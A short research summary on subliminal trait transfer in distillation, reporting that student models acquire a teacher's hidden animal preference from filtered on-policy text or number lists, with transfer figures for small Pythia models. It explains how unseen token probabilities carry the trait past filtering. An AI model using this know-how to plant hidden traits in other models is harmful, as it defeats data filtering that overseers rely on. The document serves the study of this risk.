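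Training on on-policy text does not prevent a student model from picking up a trait its teacher has. Tang, Anand and Paulo had students write continuations of ordinary documents, removed any that mentioned the animal the teacher preferred, and trained the students on the teacher's next-token probabilities. The students still acquired the preference. Part of the signal came from the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names that weren't in the text. Leaving those names out of the loss sharply reduced the transfer, but did not eliminate it when teacher and student came from the same model.

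Answers from an unrelated model can also carry the risk. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different starting models, but Tang, Anand and Paulo found some. When small Pythia models learned from number lists, 97% of students trained by a copy of the same model showed a stronger preference than every control, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points among them. When the starting weights and the order of the pre-training data both differed, 19% did, and the median increase was 0.8 points. With on-policy distillation, sharing a starting model gave no consistent advantage. These were mostly preferences for animals in small models without instruction training, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a large chat model.
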